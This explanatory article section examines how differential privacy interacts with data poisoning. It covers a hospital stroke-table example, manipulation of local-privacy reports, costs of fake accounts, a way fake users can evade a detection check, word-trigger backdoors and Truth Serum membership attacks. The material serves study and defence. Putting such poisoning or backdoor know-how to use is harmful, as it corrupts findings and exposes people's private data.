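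Waheed and colleagues attribute this pattern to the limit that Ma and colleagues proved. The limit predicts that protection weakens as the attack grows, but it cannot explain the figures. At ε = 8, even one false record could make a result nearly 3,000 times as likely, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing against 67. Clipping probably explains much of the pattern. A few dozen examples with a strange word can normally influence a model strongly, and clipping reduces the influence of each one. It does not help when thousands of examples all push the model in the same direction. The 250 swaps in the stroke table alter 5% of the records, the same share as the largest attack here, so the hospital should not expect private training to remove the false correlation.

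A filter designed for this kind of backdoor did better in the same study. It deletes words that seem out of place in a sentence. It held the attack's success to about 8% at every size and lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points. But it would find nothing to delete in a table where every value looks normal. Waheed and colleagues also cite research in which private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, because privacy and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same records.

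### Guaranteeing a single prediction

Differential privacy can also guarantee individual predictions, as partition voting does. Suppose private training has a 95% chance of producing a model that predicts no stroke for a certain patient. An attacker who changes k records can raise the chance of a stroke prediction from 5% to at most 0.05 × exp(kε). With ε at 0.1, this stays below one half for up to 23 records, so the majority prediction cannot change. Sosnin and colleagues describe such guarantees as statistical, meaning that they limit how often training can go wrong, but a particular model may still give the wrong answer.

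*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees from the same training. A method that satisfies differential privacy with one pair of ε and δ also satisfies it with many others, and the paper uses the whole range. It also treats added and removed records separately, and its guarantees extend to backdoors. The paper corrects an earlier analysis that did not fully account for the growing influence of larger groups of records.

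To use such a guarantee, the hospital has to train many models to estimate the 95%. That takes time and can weaken privacy, because each model trained on the same patients may reveal a little more about them. In the worst case the values of ε add up, so 100 models with an ε of 0.1 each could have a combined ε of 10.

### When each person adds the noise

In all these examples, the hospital collects true records and adds randomness afterwards. In local differential privacy, each person's device adds noise before sending a report, so the collector never sees a true answer. Google has used this method to collect the default homepages of Chrome users, and Apple has used it to find popular emojis.

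The simplest version is randomised response. Suppose 10,000 patients report by phone whether they have had a stroke, 1 for yes and 0 for no, with ε at 0.5. Each phone sends the true answer with probability p and the opposite with probability q, where

p = exp(0.5) / [exp(0.5) + 1] = 62.2% and q = 37.8%

If 1,000 patients have had a stroke, the hospital receives about 4,020 ones. It estimates the number of strokes from the number of ones, C, and the number of patients, n:

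(C − nq) / (p − q)

Subtracting nq, or 3,775, leaves 245, and dividing by p − q, or 0.245, gives the correct 1,000. If an attacker changes one report from 0 to 1 after the phone has added its noise, this division raises the estimate by 1/0.245, or 4.08 strokes, because the formula corrects for noise that the false report does not contain. A patient who lied to the phone and let it add noise as usual would raise the estimate by only 1 on average.

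| ε | Chance that a phone sends the true answer | Effect of changing one report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 strokes |
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 strokes |
| 0.5 | 62% | 4.1 strokes |
| 0.1 | 52% | 20 strokes |

Stronger privacy makes a false report more powerful here, whereas it limits false records when the hospital adds the noise itself.

Local noise reduces the number of changes needed to plant a strong false effect but increases the number needed for a barely significant one. Suppose the hospital knows who took the drug and receives only the stroke column through noisy reports, which start out evenly divided between the two groups. Making the risks appear to be 15% and 5% takes about 124 changed reports, compared with 500 changed records in the ordinary table. Making the difference barely significant takes about 98 changes instead of 60, because the noise makes weak correlations harder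 to detect.

### Attacks on local privacy

A better formula cannot avoid the problem. In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) explain that a private message must be almost independent of the sender's data. To learn anything, the collector has to amplify very small differences between messages, which amplifies false messages too. They prove that in any protocol without several rounds of communication, an attacker who controls m of n people can shift an estimated average by an amount proportional to m/(εn), whereas lying about the original data shifts it by only about m/n.

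Questions with many possible answers are even more vulnerable. If people report which of d words they typed, the attacker can distort the estimated frequencies by roughly

m√d / (εn)

With 10,000 possible words and ε = 0.5, this is about 200 times the effect of lying, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. An attacker who controlled around 0.5% of users could then make the results worthless. Cheu and colleagues also found that protocols that are equally accurate when users are honest can differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026) likewise treats an attacker who can alter reports after the noise is added as stronger than one who can only contaminate the original data.

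Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, studied attackers who want to make chosen items look popular, such as a company promoting its own app. In one common protocol, each phone sends a list with one bit for every item. Before the noise, an honest list contains a single 1, but a fake user can send a 1 for every item the attacker wants to promote. If β is the share of fake users and the r promoted items have a combined true share of f, their estimated share rises by

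β(2r − f) + 2βr / [exp(ε) − 1]

When 5% of users are fake and ε is 1, an item that 1% of people use appears to be used by nearly 17%. If the fake users lied only about their choice and otherwise followed the protocol, it would appear to be used by 6%. In experiments on three datasets, 5% fake users were enough to put ten randomly chosen items among the top 15.

Such an attack could be cheap. Cao and colleagues quote black-market prices of $0.004 to $0.03 for a Hotmail account. An attacker would need about 53,000 accounts to make up 5% of a survey with a million genuine users. At those prices, the accounts would cost roughly $200 to $1,600.

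Weakening the privacy does not solve the problem. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) describes attacks on estimated averages and variances that work better when ε is large, meaning privacy is weaker. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) extends this research to networks, where a triangle is three people who are all connected to one another.

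### Defences for noisy reports

Attacks often produce impossible totals, so collectors can rescale their estimates to make every share non-negative and the sum 100%. In one test, Cao and colleagues found that this reduced an attacker's combined gain across ten promoted items from 158 percentage points to 46. Checking the reports for suspicious patterns reduced it almost to zero. But in a protocol that shortens reports by hashing them, the attacker still gained 43 points when the collector used both methods.

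*Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a better way to recognise fake users. With 100 items and ε at 1, honest reports contain about 27 ones on average, but only about 9% contain exactly 27, so fake users who all send exactly 27 stand out. Among 10,000 reports, 5% of them fake, about 1,350 would contain exactly 27 ones instead of the expected 900. The method then looks for items that appear in unusually many of these reports. It scored about 0.8 in most tests of the main attack, compared with 0.3 for the earlier method, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed fakes and false accusations.

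Li and colleagues also showed how to evade this check. If the fake users vary the number of ones as honest phones do, the collector can no longer pick them out. The collector can still detect an attack by adding up the estimated counts of all items that clearly exceed the noise and checking whether the sum is larger than the number of users. This second check was right in almost every setting tested, but it is less reliable for small attacks. It also doesn't identify the fake users, so after detecting an attack the collector has to repeat the survey or repair the estimates. Neither check can catch people who lie about their data and let their phones add the noise normally.

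A more thorough solution is to prevent people from choosing the noise. Cheu and colleagues recommend software that proves it added the noise correctly, or cryptographic methods that produce the same result as a trusted collector. In *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026), users send their values without adding noise, and an intermediate server with trusted processors protects their privacy. An attacker then gains no more than they could by lying about their original data.

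The problem also exists in federated learning if each hospital adds noise to its own contribution. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) examines backdoor attacks on such systems. A dishonest hospital might hide a poisoned contribution among the noisy ones. Alternatively, it might leave out the noise to make its contribution more effective, but the contribution could then stand out from the others.

### How poisoning reveals other people's data

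False records can also break the confidentiality of genuine ones. In the *Truth Serum* attacks, Tramèr and colleagues tested whether a photograph was in a model's training data by adding copies of it with a wrong label. A model trained on these copies learns the wrong label, so the genuine photograph, if present, is an exception and has a much larger effect on the model. Correctly labelled copies would not have revealed its presence, because the model would have learned to recognise the photograph either way.

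Without poisoning, every model was at least 99.98% confident that one photograph of a ship showed a ship, whether or not the photograph was in its training data. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies, confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% for models that had trained on the genuine photograph and from 0% to 2.4% for the others. Confidence above 2.4% therefore revealed that a model had trained on the genuine photograph.

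The researchers repeated the attack for 250 photographs and 128 models, each trained on a random half of a set of 50,000 photographs. The eight copies that raised the success rate to 59%, at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, made up only about 0.03% of a model's training data. All the copies of a photograph needed the same wrong label, because giving them different wrong labels made the attack less successful than no poisoning at all.

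The records that had seemed safest lost the most protection. Among the 5% of photographs that were hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the success rate from 0.1% to 43%. In another test, attackers who knew a person's other details targeted a model that predicted income from census data. Adding 16 false records raised the share of women they could correctly identify as women from 1% to 30%, at the same rate of false alarms.

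Waheed and colleagues later found that a well-trained model for celebrity portraits resisted an ordinary attack of this type, but they did not combine the attack with poisoning. A model that passes such a test may still reveal its training data to someone who can add records to it.

Differential privacy protects against this attack however many false records the attacker adds. The attacker is trying to distinguish two databases that contain the same false records and differ only in the target's record. The attacker's success rate can therefore be at most exp(ε) times the false alarm rate. With ε at 1 and one false alarm in 1,000, the success rate could not exceed 0.27%. At the same false alarm rate, a success rate of 59% would require an ε of at least 6.4. The form of differential privacy used for neural networks adds δ, which is normally tiny, to these limits.

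Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler defence that limits how much any one example can affect training. A moderate limit made the attack on single photographs much weaker but did nothing against an attacker who supplied half of the training data. A much stricter limit reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

### Choosing both properties

Robustness and privacy are mathematically close, because both limit how much a small group of records can influence the result. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses general methods for turning a robust analysis into a private one and vice versa. But differential privacy protects one patient's confidentiality far better than it protects a finding against 500 false records.

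A hospital that wants both differential privacy and protection against poisoning should collect exact, signed records, check them for tampering, and add noise only to the results it releases. Adding noise first would hide the small discrepancies that auditors look for. Auditors need the exact records, and patients have to trust the hospital with them. If patients don't, secure aggregation can hide individual answers while the system adds noise to the total.

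The limit on poisoning is useful only if the hospital also restricts how many records one person can change. With an ε of 0.1, a clerk who can alter ten records can make a false conclusion at most 2.7 times as likely. The hospital also has to add up the ε values of everything it releases from the same records. If it publishes 50 results with an ε of 0.1 each, the total can reach 5, and a single false record could then make some combination of results 148 times as likely.

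If people will answer only when their phones add the noise, the collector can at least calculate how many fake accounts it would take to produce a surprising result. In the stroke survey with ε at 0.5, each fake account that reports a stroke adds about 2.5 to the estimated number of strokes, so 100 of them could add about 250.
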